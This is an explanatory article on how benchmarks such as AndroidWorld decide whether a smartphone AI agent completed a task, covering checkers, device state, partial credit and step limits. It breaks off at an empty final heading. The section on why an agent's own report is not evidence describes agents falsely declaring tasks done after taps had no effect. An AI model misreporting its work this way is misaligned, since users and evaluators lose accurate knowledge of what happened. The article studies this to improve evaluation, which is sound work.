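# Evaluating smartphone agents: how a benchmark decides whether a phone task was done

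## What is being graded when an AI agent operates a phone

A smartphone agent is an AI system that carries out a spoken or written request by operating a phone. It taps, types and swipes much as a person would, or sends the phone commands, and it stops when it judges the request fulfilled or impossible. *MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) notes that older assistants such as Siri could act inside another company's app only if its developers had built a connection for them. An agent that works through the screen can in principle use any app.

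A benchmark for smartphone agents is a set of requests and a way to decide whether the agent did what was asked on each attempt. Deciding this is harder than it looks because a calendar app, unlike a game, has no built-in score. The people who build the benchmark must judge success themselves, and they can get it wrong.

### The parts of a phone test

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 116 task templates (requests with blanks for details such as names and dates) across 20 Android apps. For most of them, a program decides whether the agent succeeded by inspecting device state (what the phone has stored in its app databases, files and settings). Other researchers have since built their own tests on it.

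One AndroidWorld template is a request to create an event in Simple Calendar Pro, an open-source calendar app. The template has blanks for the date, hour, title, description and length. With the blanks filled in, the request might be to create an event on 20 October 2023 at 14h, titled "Call with Anna", with the description "Go over the budget", lasting 30 minutes. A number called the seed determines which values fill the blanks, so another team can repeat the same test.

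Before the agent starts, the test puts the phone into a known condition. AndroidWorld uses an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, and sets its clock to the same minute of 15 October 2023 for every task. For a task about deleting calendar events, the set-up code writes those events into the app's database, along with others that the agent should leave alone. This preparation also affects grading, because an agent could pass by doing nothing if a "Call with Anna" were already in the calendar at the right hour.

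The agent sees the phone through a screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is the structured list of on-screen elements that Android provides for assistive software such as screen readers. Each entry gives an element's type, text and position, and flags such as whether someone can tap it or whether a box is checked. One agent that Rawles and colleagues tested in AndroidWorld went wrong because it did not recognise that the "All-day" checkbox in the calendar app's form was unchecked. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, counted around 200 elements on an average screen. The tree can still miss embedded web pages and anything an app draws directly onto the screen. Many recent agents work from screenshots alone.

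The agent then chooses an action, such as tapping a point on the screen, long-pressing, typing text, scrolling, pressing the back or home button, or opening an app. AndroidWorld sends these actions to the phone through adb (Android Debug Bridge), a command-line tool that lets a computer read from and control an Android device. To add the call with Anna, the agent might open the calendar, tap the button for a new event, fill in the title, description, date, time and length, and tap Save. After each action, it gets a new view of the screen and chooses the next action.

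A run is one attempt at one task. It ends when the agent issues a stop signal or reaches the step limit, the maximum number of actions the test allows. In AndroidWorld, the stop signal is a "status" action that declares the task complete or infeasible. The run leaves behind the phone in its final state and the trajectory, an ordered record of the screenshots, actions and agent's messages.

The last part is the grader. It may be a checker (a fixed program that tests set conditions) or a model judge (an AI model that reads the trajectory and gives a verdict). AndroidWorld's checker for the calendar task looks for an event that matches the requested details.

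A grader can make two kinds of error. It can pass a run in which the agent did not do the task properly, which is a false pass, or fail a run in which the agent did, which is a false fail. If the checker compared only the title and the date, an agent that saved Anna's call for two in the morning would get a false pass. An agent that saved the event exactly as requested would get a false fail if, for example, the grader accepted only one order of filling in the form and the agent used another.

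### Early tests compared each action with a human's

Most early tests used recordings instead of a live phone. Researchers paid people to carry out tasks and recorded every screen and action. An agent later saw one recorded screen at a time and chose its next action, and a program compared that choice with what the person had done. This is called action matching.

*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) used action matching on a collection of 715,142 recorded demonstrations because apps give no signal of success, and having people watch agents in real time takes constant attention and is error-prone. The paper describes this method as cheaper and reproducible "at the expense of accuracy".

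Their program counted two taps as the same if they were within 14% of the screen of each other, or if both fell inside the same detected element's box after it was enlarged to 240% of its size. Two scrolls matched if both were vertical or both horizontal. The partial score was the share of steps that matched, and a complete match required all of them. These rules were loose in some cases. A calendar's month view has seven columns, each about 14% of the screen's width, so a tap on the 21st could match a demonstration that tapped the 20th. The rules were too strict in other cases. Pressing the system's back button and tapping an app's own back arrow usually do the same thing, but they are in different places, and the program treated them as different actions.

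When people judged a sample of the same agent's runs, they typically passed more than complete matching did, because a task often has several valid next actions. Rawles and colleagues therefore called the complete-match score a lower bound on the true success rate. The sample was small and covered one agent, Google's own apps and about 87 runs for each way of splitting the data.

Li and colleagues corrected some of these faults when they scored agents on AndroidControl, a collection of 15,283 demonstrations across 833 apps. They accepted a tap anywhere within the target element. They also treated the system's back action as equivalent to tapping the on-screen back button, and opening an app by command as equivalent to tapping its name. They measured step-wise accuracy, the share of single actions that were right. They calculated that if steps succeed independently and the agent never recovers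 from a mistake, finishing a five-step task 95% of the time requires 99% accuracy at each step. Their best model reached 71.5% step-wise accuracy when given only the overall request. By the same calculation, it would finish fewer than 20% of five-step tasks.

That arithmetic assumes the agent never recovers from a mistake, and action matching cannot measure recovery. Every screen comes from the human's recorded run, so an agent that picks a wrong action at step two still sees the human's screen at step three. The error doesn't change what the agent sees next, and the agent gets no chance to fix it. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a recent benchmark on recovery from mistakes, describes AndroidControl's data as scorable at any step "but without consequences".

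A better matching rule does not remove the problem of alternative routes, because no collection of demonstrations can list every acceptable path. In the calendar form, an agent can enter the title and the date in either order. *LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rental-car search with three filters, which a user can apply in any order. A grader with only one order on file fails the others. The paper also points out that differently worded searches often bring up the same result.

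Loosening the comparison produces false passes instead. One proposal was to pass any run that contained the demonstrated actions in the right order, whatever else the agent did in between. Wang and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the task is to go from page 1 to page 3 by tapping "next" twice. An agent that taps next, previous, next would pass because it made both required taps, even though it ended on page 2.

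The demonstrations can also be wrong. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) reported in *AndroidControl-Curated* that about 30% of AndroidControl had ambiguous requests, unrecognised alternatives or factual errors. When the request was to look for a venison goulash recipe, the recorded answer was to type the text, so an agent that first tapped the search bar got no credit. In another task, search results were already on the screen and the recorded answer was a pointless swipe to the left. Correcting both the matching rule and the data raised the score of one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, from 61.2% to 76.5%.

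That 15.3-point jump is somewhat less meaningful than it looks. Accepting taps anywhere within the target element, instead of requiring exact coordinates, accounted for 10.5 points, and Li and colleagues had already done this in 2024. The remaining 4.8 points came from corrected data, but Leung and colleagues looked for errors only among samples that three chosen agents, including Qwen, had all failed. That search finds correct actions marked as failures but misses incorrect actions marked as passes.

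By 2024 the case for running agents on a working phone and grading the outcome was well established, and Rawles and colleagues built AndroidWorld on that approach. People who train agents still use action matching as an easy secondary test. *Learning with Challenges* (2026), a paper on training data, reports action-matching results alongside AndroidWorld results. It accepts typed text whose similarity to the reference is above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is identical, so "Call with Anne" would be accepted in place of "Call with Anna", with a similarity of about 0.93.

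### Three kinds of evidence

After the agent has worked on a live phone, the grader can use the device state, the screen contents, or the record of the run.

Device state is the most direct evidence for a task like creating the calendar event. If the app's database holds a call with Anna at the right time and of the right length, the event exists, regardless of the order in which the agent filled in the form or how many wrong menus it opened first. Stored data also changes less than an app's appearance. But a checker can read only data that the phone has stored and the tester can access, which is why AndroidWorld uses apps that need no login and keep their data on the device. The checker also tests only the conditions someone wrote down, so an agent that created Anna's event and deleted the dentist appointment would pass a check that looked only for Anna's event. The final state may also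 not show everything the agent did. If the agent sends an invitation to the wrong person and later removes the event from the calendar, that person has still received the invitation.

Reading the screen helps when a grader cannot reach the stored data. One AndroidWorld task is to set a timer without starting it, and the benchmark grades it by reading the displayed time. But the screen shows only the current page at one moment, so it can miss whether the agent saved its work. A calendar form with every field filled in correctly looks finished, but no event exists until the agent taps Save. Wang and colleagues met this problem with notes. After the agent taps the save button, an app may show a brief message and stay on the same page, so a slightly later check finds the same text whether or not the agent saved it. Their benchmark grades during the run, so it cannot open another page to check,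 because that would change the screen the agent is working on. For these tasks, they combine the text on the screen with a signal from Android that the button was pressed.

The record of the run shows the steps the agent took, which the other two leave out. It can show that the agent opened the banking app on its way to the calendar, or that it deleted an event and put it back. A person or a model judge can read it even when nobody has written a checker for the task. It is weaker evidence of what those steps did to the phone. A logged tap shows that the agent sent the tap, but the phone may have ignored it. Developers can make a button's touch-sensitive area larger than the button looks, so even the coordinates and a screenshot can't show for certain which button a tap reached. Screenshots help, but they capture only what was on display between actions.

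### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

The trajectory normally ends with the agent's statement that it has finished. A benchmark shouldn't count this statement as success, because the agent bases it on the same reading of the screen that guided its actions. If the agent has misread the screen, it will usually misreport the result as well.

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, August 2026) produced such cases by disturbing the phone on purpose. The study ran eight openly available agents on AndroidWorld's tasks with its checkers unchanged, but added conditions that occur on real phones, such as pop-ups, larger text, slow responses and taps that the phone silently drops. When a tap had no effect, agents often tried again. In other runs they carried on as if it had worked, and these runs often ended with the agent declaring the task complete "on a screen that never advanced". In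 the calendar example, the agent's tap on Save would have no effect, but the agent would still report that Anna's call is booked.

Two cases show how ordinary the errors are. In one, the task was to turn the screen brightness to maximum. A message notification appeared, and the agent dismissed it, landed on the home screen and reported success without touching the brightness slider. In the other, smaller text had shifted the layout of a contact form, and the agent typed the phone number into the Company field and saved the contact. AndroidWorld's checker failed that run because the number was in the wrong field. A grader that relied on the agent's own report would have passed it.

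Liu and colleagues do not give a count of false reports of success, and they introduced the disturbances themselves, so their study cannot show how often false reports happen on an undisturbed phone. There is some sign that they do happen there. The researchers added a step in which one of the agents compared the screen with what it had meant to achieve and looked for other signs that it had gone off course. Its failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The step targets several kinds of mistake, so only part of that gain can come from catching false reports.

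Wang and colleagues found that some agents also keep going after the task is complete, and their benchmark counts these late stops separately from early ones. An agent that saves Anna's call correctly but keeps tapping until the step limit has still created the event, though it never reported success.

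## Writing the success criterion: goals, answers, partial credit and step limits

Whether that agent passes depends on rules the benchmark's writers set before the run. They have to turn each request into a condition that is either true or false. They also decide how to treat half-finished work, when to check, and how many actions to allow.

For the call with Anna, Rawles and colleagues write the condition in code as `event_exists(event)`, which requires the calendar to hold an event with all the requested details. The same values fill the blanks in the request and in the condition, so the two still match when the seed changes. A good condition tests every detail in the request and nothing else. The request doesn't mention a reminder, so the event should pass with or without one. If the request had not mentioned a length, a grader that required 30 minutes would produce false fails.

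### What to test for each kind of request

Most AndroidWorld tasks are requests to change something on the phone. If the request is to add an event, the grader checks for the new event. If the request is to delete an event, the grader should confirm that it is gone and that the others remain, because an agent that emptied the calendar would also have removed the right event. In the "verify" versions of AndroidWorld's Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and brightness tasks, the phone is already in the requested state, and the agent only has to confirm the setting and stop. Rawles and colleagues found that agents sometimes struggled even with these.

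Another 25 of the 116 templates are questions, such as which events the user has on a certain date. The agent replies through an "answer" action, and the grader compares the reply with the expected text. For this to work, the phone must hold only one right answer. For example, the set-up code for one task puts an event called "Data Dive" on 15 October 2023 and keeps the randomly generated filler events off that date, because a filler event on the same day would make the expected answer wrong.

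The question also specifies the reply format, which is either a comma-separated list of titles or a single whole number. This makes the comparison simple, but an agent that finds the right event may fail if it replies in a full sentence. Comparing the reply doesn't show whether the agent changed anything while looking, so a careful grader would also check that the calendar is unchanged.

Some tasks ask the agent to prepare something without committing it. One AndroidWorld task is to set a timer without starting it, and another is to fill in a new contact's details with the instruction "Do NOT hit save". Such tasks need two tests. For the contact, the form must show the right details and the contact must not exist yet. A grader that checked only for the missing contact would pass an agent that never touched the phone. For the timer, AndroidWorld checks the displayed time, which can catch a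 running timer because the countdown soon stops matching the requested time. But an agent that started the timer and then reset it could still pass.

When a request is impossible, the agent should say so and leave the phone unchanged, and the grader should check both. AndroidWorld lets agents declare a task infeasible, but its published list has categories only for tasks to complete and questions to answer, and none for impossible requests.

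Impossible requests can still arise by accident. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an agent that keeps notes on how apps behave, examines the AndroidWorld tasks that agents often fail. One task asks the agent to delete all recipes that use a certain ingredient, but the template sometimes picks an ingredient that no recipe contains, such as black garlic. Wang and colleagues call this request impossible to satisfy, but it could also mean that there is nothing to delete. Under that reading, an agent that checks the recipes and deletes none has done the task. The task's writers need to choose a reading before they can grade the run.

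### When the wording allows two answers

Suppose Anna's call is at 3pm and a dentist appointment is at 4pm. If asked for the first event after 3pm, many people would name the dentist appointment, but AndroidWorld's checker would fail that answer. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, report that every version of this task puts the expected event exactly at the time in the question, so an agent passes only if it takes "after 3pm" to include 3pm. The paper comes from Minitap, a company that builds phone agents. Across several configurations of the first version of Minitap's agent, 16 of 24 runs passed this task. The paper does not include how many of the other eight failed because of the wording.

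Spelling causes a similar problem in OpenTracks, an app that records sports. Some AndroidWorld tasks use "skate boarding" where other entries in the app use "skateboarding", and the checker treats these as different activities. If the user did 30 minutes under one spelling and 20 under the other, the checker's total for the week is 30, while a sensible reader might answer 50.

No checker can resolve an unclear request, because the phone doesn't record what the user meant. The calendar database lists Anna's call at 3pm, but not whether the user meant "after 3pm" to include it. If the checker accepts only Anna's call, it fails agents that read "after 3pm" as excluding 3pm. Accepting the dentist as well would also pass an agent that gave that answer because it overlooked Anna's call.

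Agent developers can work around this by learning the benchmark's conventions. Favreau and colleagues told the later version of their agent to include anything exactly at a limit unless the request contains the word "strictly". It passed the 3pm task in all three runs, although the full first version had already passed it in both of its runs. The rule would also give some users the wrong answer, such as someone who already knows about the 3pm call and wants to know what comes next.

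Fixing the request is better. The writers could say "at or after 3pm", or avoid placing events at exactly 3pm so that both readings give the same answer. They could also use the app's own spelling for activities.

Having people try the tasks helps to find such problems. Six volunteers with programming skills worked through AndroidWorld's tasks during development and found more than 30 bugs, which the developers fixed. Two software engineers then tried the tasks, with one attempt at each, and succeeded on 80%. Most of their errors were misreadings or small slips, such as a wrong file extension. If a careful person misreads a task, its wording is worth checking again. Each template needs more than one trial because some problems appear only with certain values in the blanks. In the final test by Favreau and colleagues, the skateboarding problem affected one of 15 runs on OpenTracks tasks.

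Real users are often vague, however, and a benchmark without vague tasks can't test how an agent handles them. MobileWorld, a newer and harder benchmark, includes tasks that deliberately omit essential information, which the agent is supposed to ask the user for. In *MAPLE*, Wang and colleagues gave an existing agent three rules about when to ask, and the number of these tasks it solved rose from 14 to 23 out of 44. One rule forbids the agent to search the phone's contacts for a missing phone number, though many people would consider that search a sensible first step. So the score partly depends on whether the agent's instructions match the benchmark writers' view of when to ask.

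### Partial credit

Some requests have two parts. One AndroidWorld task is to create a note in an app called Markor and send its contents to a phone number by text message. The benchmark tests each part separately, gives 1 or 0 for each, and takes the average:

score = (note exists + message exists) / 2

An agent that writes the note correctly but texts it to the wrong number scores 0.5. Rawles and colleagues consider partial scores useful for improving agents because they show progress that a plain fail would hide.

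The same runs can then give different success rates. Suppose an agent attempts this task ten times. It completes both parts in six runs, writes only the note in three, and does neither in one. The average score is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 10, or 75%. Favreau and colleagues instead count a run as solved only if it scores above 0.5, which gives 60%. The 60% figure is closer to what a user would care about, since the message never reached the right person in the other four runs.

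If any score above 0.5 counts as success, a successful agent is sure to have done everything only when the task has two equal parts. With three equal parts, an agent that completed two would score 0.67 and pass. MobileMiniWoB++, a set of 92 short web-page exercises that comes with AndroidWorld, avoids this by requiring a score of exactly 1.

Averaging also treats all parts as equally important. An agent gets 0.5 whether it only saves the note or only sends the message. The user can still send a saved note later, but cannot take back a sent message.

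### When to check

AndroidWorld's checker tests the phone once, after the agent has stopped. Favreau and colleagues count a run as solved only if the agent itself ended it. A benchmark can also check throughout the run and end it as soon as the success condition is true. B-MoCA, an early benchmark with simple tasks such as turning on airplane mode, works this way. So does MobileMiniWoB++, which normally checks after each of the agent's steps. Favreau and colleagues checked every two seconds instead, so a run could end while the agent was still working.

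The two methods disagree when an agent reaches the goal but does not stop there:

| What the agent does | One check, after the agent stops | Checks throughout the run |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Anna's call and stops | Pass | Pass |
| Saves the call, deletes it by mistake and stops | Fail | Pass |
| Saves the call and keeps tapping until the step limit | Fail, if the agent must stop by itself | Pass |

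The single check works better for the deleted event, because the user ends up without the event. The agent that never stops is harder to judge. It can operate the app, but it hasn't recognised that it is finished, and a user would not know when to take the phone back. Checking throughout the run measures only whether the agent can reach the goal, while the single check also measures whether it can recognise that it has done so.

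Checking for success throughout a run works poorly when the request includes something the agent must not do. If the task is to set a timer without starting it, the run ends as a success when the right time appears, before the agent can press Start. If the task is to delete one event, the run ends when that event is gone, even if the agent was about to delete another.

### What the step limit does

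Rawles and colleagues set AndroidWorld's step limits at about twice the number of actions people needed. The limits also stop agents from looping forever. The published limits are 10 actions for turning off Wi-Fi, 34 for creating an event like Anna's, and 120 for saving a route in a maps app.

The step limit can change a score a great deal. In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) scored the same runs under two sets of rules. The paper compares ScopeAct, an agent in which a large model plans the task and a smaller, cheaper one chooses most of the actions, with ten other agents, using 348 runs for each. The looser rules allowed 100 actions and 30 minutes, and used a corrected checker that accepts some valid results the original rejects. The stricter rules used the original checker and AndroidWorld's own limits, which have a median of 12 actions.

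ScopeAct scored 96.3% under the looser rules and 81.0% under the stricter ones. Most of that gap comes from the step limit, which removed 47 successes, or 13.5 percentage points. The corrected checker added 6 successes, or 1.7 points. Another agent, MobileWorld PE, fell from 91.4% to 62.9%. The corrections changed at most 12 results for any agent, so the step limit must account for at least 25 of those 28.5 points.

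The agents' ranking also changed. M3A, the agent Rawles and colleagues built to try out AndroidWorld, scored 88.8% under the looser rules, slightly below MobileWorld PE. Under the stricter rules it scored 79.3%, more than 16 points above MobileWorld PE. M3A averaged 13.5 actions per run and MobileWorld PE averaged 18.6, so a tight limit was more likely to cut off MobileWorld PE's runs.

A step limit also depends on what counts as a step. Zhang counts each decision as one action, even if it sets off several operations on the phone. Entering "Go over the budget" as a block of text is therefore one action, but typing it on the on-screen keyboard takes 18. When Zhang made ScopeAct type one key at a time, its average rose from 14.3 actions to 34.7. Its score fell to 49.7% under the stricter rules, compared with 77.6% under the looser ones.

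AndroidWorld's step limit had no effect in the tests by Favreau and colleagues, because their system carries out the whole task within what the benchmark counts as a single step. They set their own limits, including a maximum of 30 minutes per task for the first version. That version succeeded in 193 of 232 runs, or 83.2%, but 35 of the successful runs used more taps, swipes and other actions than AndroidWorld allows. Counting those 35 as failures would lower its score to 68.1%.

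A tight step limit is meant to stop an agent from passing by trying everything until something works. Trial and error keeps the user waiting, and each wrong tap could change something by accident. Long runs also cost more, and agents tested under different limits are hard to compare.

The argument for a loose limit is that a tight one can fail a capable agent over a small detour. An agent that taps the wrong menu and goes back may run out of actions just before it finishes. In *MAPLE*, Wang and colleagues tripled AndroidWorld's limits, and their agent's score rose from 75.9% to 81.0%. The average run grew only from 12.75 actions to 15.39. They argue that an agent guessing at random would have used far more of the extra actions, so theirs was mostly correcting its mistakes. The gain amounts to about six tasks and comes from separate runs, so chance may explain some of it.

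AndroidWorld's step limits are also tighter for some tasks than for others. In Zhang's tests, ScopeAct used a median of 75% of the allowed actions on medium-difficulty tasks but only 64% on hard ones. It therefore did worse on medium tasks (66.7%) than on hard ones (71.9%) under the stricter rules, although it had done slightly better on medium tasks under the looser rules.

Wang and colleagues go further and say that some step limits are too short for the task. To delete duplicate recipes, for example, an agent may have to open five recipes with the same name and compare their cooking instructions. Their claim is probably too strong if the limits really are twice the number of steps people needed. But the example suggests that an agent has little room for error on these tasks, especially if it cannot remember one recipe while it reads the next.

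Benchmark writers can avoid choosing a single step limit by letting agents run longer and applying several limits afterwards, as Zhang did. This shows how much of a score depends on the extra actions. But it can be unfair to an agent that would have worked differently under a tight limit, for example by skipping a final check of its work.

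## Checking the stored state of apps and the operating system

Once the writers have defined a success condition, they need code that prepares the phone, checks whether the stored data meets the condition and cleans up afterwards.

### From set-up to clean-up

Rawles and colleagues print the code for a task that asks the agent to send a text message. Before the run, the code picks a random phone number and message, puts them into both the request and the success condition, and empties the phone's message database. After the agent stops, the code reads every message in the database and looks for one with the right number and text. Then it empties the database again.

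Emptying the message database before a task removes any matching message that was already there, and emptying it again afterwards prevents the task's own message from affecting later tasks, such as one that asks for a reply to the most recent text.

Other tasks need data on the phone before the agent starts. For a request to copy recipes from a picture into a recipe app, the set-up code puts the picture in the gallery. For a request to make a playlist in VLC, a media player, it creates the videos that the request names and some that don't belong in the playlist. Rawles and colleagues call the extra items "noise". Without them, an agent that added every video in the folder would pass.

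If a benchmark's set-up code writes directly to an app's database while the app is running, the app may keep showing the data it loaded earlier. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a paper on whether phone agents need the screen at all, includes instructions for agents that change databases by command. One is to force the app to close after each change, so that it loads the new data when it next opens. The same precaution makes sense for set-up code.

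### Where apps and Android keep their data

Many apps store structured information, such as events or expenses, in SQLite, a database system that keeps its tables in an ordinary file. Android has built-in support for SQLite, according to Android Developers' *Best practices for SQLite performance*. The file is usually in a private folder at `/data/data/<app's internal name>/databases/`. A checker can reach it through adb and search it for a row with the requested details. SQLite can hold recent changes in a separate file, whose name ends in `-wal`, before merging them into the main one, so a checker that copies only the main file could miss an event the agent has just saved.

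Notes, photos, drawings and sound recordings are often saved as separate files, so the checker looks for a file with the right name in the right folder. If the request specified the contents, it also reads the file. For Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and screen brightness, it reads the current setting from Android.

AndroidWorld's 116 templates divide up as follows:

| What the grader examines | Templates | Example |
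|---|---|---|
| An app's database | 43 | Create a calendar event |
| Files | 24 | Create a note in Markor |
| System settings and services | 16 | Turn off Wi-Fi |
| Elements on the screen | 7 | Set a timer without starting it |
| A file and a database | 1 | Create a note and send it by text message |
| The agent's reply | 25 | Count this week's sports activities |

These counts differ slightly from the labels in AndroidWorld's published task list. The list labels nine calendar questions as database queries, although the agent answers them in a reply. It also labels two VLC playlist tasks and two settings tasks as text matching, although they require the agent to change something on the phone.

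Checking stored data has two advantages over checking the screen. One piece of code can serve many apps, since checking that a file exists works the same way for a note, a recording or a drawing. The check also doesn't depend on where an app puts its buttons. Rawles and colleagues' agent scored 28.4% on an older phone model with an older version of Android, where the layouts differed. Its scores on the usual set-up ranged from 26.3% to 33.2% across three seeds, so the change of phone and Android version made no clear difference.

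### The calendar check, row by row

Suppose the calendar holds two events when the agent starts work on the call with Anna. This simplified version of the app's table leaves out most columns:

| ID | Title | Start | End | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team lunch | 18 Oct 2023, 12:00 | 18 Oct 2023, 13:00 | Bring the plan |
| 2 | Dentist | 20 Oct 2023, 16:00 | 20 Oct 2023, 16:45 | |

After the run it holds three:

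| ID | Title | Start | End | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team lunch | 18 Oct 2023, 12:00 | 18 Oct 2023, 13:00 | Bring the plan |
| 2 | Dentist | 20 Oct 2023, 16:00 | 20 Oct 2023, 16:45 | |
| 3 | Call with Anna | 20 Oct 2023, 14:00 | 20 Oct 2023, 14:30 | Go over the budget. |

The checker builds the row it expects from the same values that filled the request, and compares the two field by field:

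| Field | Expected | Found | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Call with Anna | Call with Anna | Yes |
| Start | 20 Oct 2023, 14:00 | 20 Oct 2023, 14:00 | Yes |
| End | 20 Oct 2023, 14:30 | 20 Oct 2023, 14:30 | Yes |
| Description | Go over the budget | Go over the budget. | Depends on the rule |

The checker should ignore the ID, because the app assigns it and it isn't part of the request. The request gives a length of 30 minutes, so if the app stores an end time, the checker must calculate the end time from that length. Many apps store a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If the phone is set to Coordinated Universal Time, 14:00 on 20 October is stored as 1697810400. If it is set to New York time, the stored number for the same request should be 14,400 higher.

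The description has a full stop that was not in the request. An exact comparison would fail the run, though few users would mind the extra full stop. The checker could ignore punctuation and capital letters, or accept any text that is similar enough. One common measure gives the description with the full stop a similarity of 0.97 to the requested text, and gives "Call with Anne" a similarity of 0.93 to "Call with Anna". A threshold of 0.95 would accept the full stop and reject the wrong name.

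That threshold fails on longer text. If the description were "Send the signed budget to Anna before 3pm on Friday" and the agent typed "5pm", the similarity would be 0.98, so a serious mistake would score higher than a harmless full stop. It is safer to require exact names, numbers and times, and to be lenient only about punctuation, spacing and capitals.

The remaining decision is what to do about the other rows. A checker can look only for the expected row, or it can compare the whole table before and after the run:

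| Calendar after the run | Look for the expected row | Compare the whole table |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's call added, other events unchanged | Pass | Pass |
| Anna's call added twice | Pass | Fail |
| Anna's call added, dentist appointment gone | Pass | Fail |
| Anna's call saved at 02:00 | Fail | Fail |

AndroidWorld's documentation shows both kinds of check. The published condition for the calendar task, `event_exists(event)`, checks only that the expected row exists, so adding or deleting other events would not cause a failure. The VLC condition requires the stored playlist to equal the requested list, so one extra or missing video fails the run.

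The published condition for deleting all events on a certain day is `!sql_rows_exist(expected_events)`, where the exclamation mark means "not". It checks that those events are gone but not that the others remain. Rawles and colleagues present these conditions as simplified code, so the actual program may check more.

### Why random values need a more general checker

Because the task's values are random, the correct calendar differs from seed to seed. The benchmark therefore can't compare the result with one saved copy, as it could if every run asked for the same call with Anna.

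One of AndroidWorld's templates asks for a repeating calendar event. H Company's *Android World Task*, a recording of an agent at work, shows an example in which the event is titled "Review session for Budget Planning", starts on 15 October 2023 at 14h and repeats weekly. Its description begins "We will understand business objectives". Rawles and colleagues show another run with the same title, date and time, but with a description that begins "We will understand software updates". A checker with the first description written into it would mark a correct result in the second run as wrong.

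The blank for how often the event repeats is harder to handle. An event that repeats forever cannot have a row for every date, so the app stores a rule, such as "every seven days", with the first event. The checker must translate each possible value of the blank into the app's format for that rule. It must also convert relative dates. With the phone's clock set to 15 October, "in two weeks from today" means 29 October.

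When a task is to answer a question, AndroidWorld derives the expected answer from the starting data by copying a value, counting matching items or adding up their values. For example, if the question is how many minutes the user ran this week and the set-up code stored runs of 20 and 30 minutes, the answer is 50. Task writers describe each question in a structured file instead of writing new code.

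Rawles and colleagues also had a language model draft such files. The drafts often had missing or invented fields, or requests that were too vague, and more complex file structures led to more mistakes. A person had to review each draft, but the team found that editing one could still be quicker than starting from scratch.

### When the stored data has no answer

AndroidWorld reads the screen for seven templates. Three involve a web page with a drawing, a maze or a multiplication. Three involve the clock app's timer or stopwatch, and one requires the agent to fill in a contact form without saving it.

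Until a timer is started, an app can keep its hours, minutes and seconds in memory and write nothing to storage. A database check would then give the same result whether the agent had entered the right time, the wrong time or none. The unsaved contact has the same problem, since it should not be in the contacts database at all. The only practical way to check either task is to inspect the screen.

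Whether this is necessary depends on the app, because some clock apps do store their timers. A template therefore can't specify the source of its evidence in advance.

### What a state check requires

Four conditions make AndroidWorld's method work:

- The tester needs privileged access. Android normally closes each app's private folder to other apps and to adb, but an emulator can run a version of Android that gives the tester full control. Without that control, a grader needs other evidence, such as the screen.
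- The apps must work without a login. An account is hard to return to the same starting state, and a company may block one that behaves like a machine.
- The data must be on the phone. If the real record is on a company's server, the phone may hold only a copy, which can be out of date.
- The app and Android versions must stay fixed. An update can rename a column or move a file, and a checker that looks in the old place would then fail correct work.

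AndroidWorld meets these conditions with Android's built-in apps and fixed versions of apps from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source software.

Most commercial apps fail at least one condition, and many fail several. An airline app, for example, usually requires an account to manage bookings, the airline stores those bookings on its server, and it can require an app update at any time. A database row on the phone might show that the agent requested a seat without showing that the airline reserved it. Some benchmark builders avoid these problems by running their own servers or building replicas of commercial apps.

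Leaving these apps out affects what the score measures. Rawles and colleagues would like to test more popular apps, but they argue that open-source ones are often harder because popular apps offer more shortcuts and clearer controls. In one of their runs, the agent kept looking for a button to delete all notes at once, when the app required it to delete them one by one. Their argument is reasonable for screen design, but it doesn't cover logins, advertisements or layouts that change from week to week. It also doesn't show how well a score in one open-source app predicts the score in another.

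### Writing the same check for 52 apps

In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this with AnyAppBench, a benchmark they built on AndroidWorld. It has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as calendars, contacts and maps. The researchers ran each template in every app in its category, using 11 apps from AndroidWorld and 41 new ones, for a total of 520 task-app pairs.

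The success condition stays the same across a category, but each pair needs a checker that can find the answer in that app. The calendar category contains Simple Calendar Pro, Etar, Fossify Calendar, KashCal and an app called Calendar. Some calendar apps keep events in their own database. Others can use Android's shared calendar store, which programs reach through an interface called a content provider. According to Android Developers' *Calendar provider*, one user can have several calendars there, belonging to different accounts. A checker for Anna's call may then need a rule for which calendars count.

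Tran and colleagues list 56 templates that they check from stored data, 28 from the screen or the app's running state, and 16 from a mixture or from different places in different apps. Setting an alarm is in the last group because two of the clock apps store alarms and timers in a form the checker can read, while the others only show them on the screen. Success means the same thing in each app, but the evidence for it is stronger in some apps than in others, so part of the difference between two apps' scores could come from their checkers.

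The team kept a pair only if it met four requirements:

1. The app supports the same user goal.
2. A checker written for that app can test the same success condition.
3. Set-up, run and check all work from start to finish in the shared test system.
4. A person can complete the task using only the six basic actions available to the agent, such as tapping, swiping and typing.

All the apps were also chosen before any agent was tested, so they couldn't be picked because agents found them difficult. Testing whether a task is the same and whether it is possible is sensible, but it doesn't establish that each checker accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one.

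Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the new ones. The drop suggests that success in one calendar app may not mean skill with calendars in general. However, some of the drop could come from errors in the new checkers or set-up code.

Tran and colleagues did not separately audit their checkers. People reviewed 559 failed runs and attributed 62 of them (11%) to a problem with the app, the emulator, permissions, the network or possibly the checker. Only one person reviewed each run, and these causes are suspected, not confirmed. Because the reviewers looked only at failed runs, they could not find false passes.

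The results for the music app SicMu Neo look suspicious. All 13 agents in the full study scored exactly 20% there, or 3 passes in 15 runs, on the five music tasks taken from AndroidWorld. In the original music app, the same agents scored between 26.7% and 93.3%. One task that every agent passed and four that every agent failed would produce this pattern. The app may be unusually difficult, but faulty set-up code or checkers could have the same effect.

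Other failures are clearly the agent's fault. When the task was to create a contact and mark it as a favourite, GPT-5.1 succeeded in Google Contacts. In Right Contact, one of the new apps, it entered the name and number but never finished saving the contact.

### What a matching row proves

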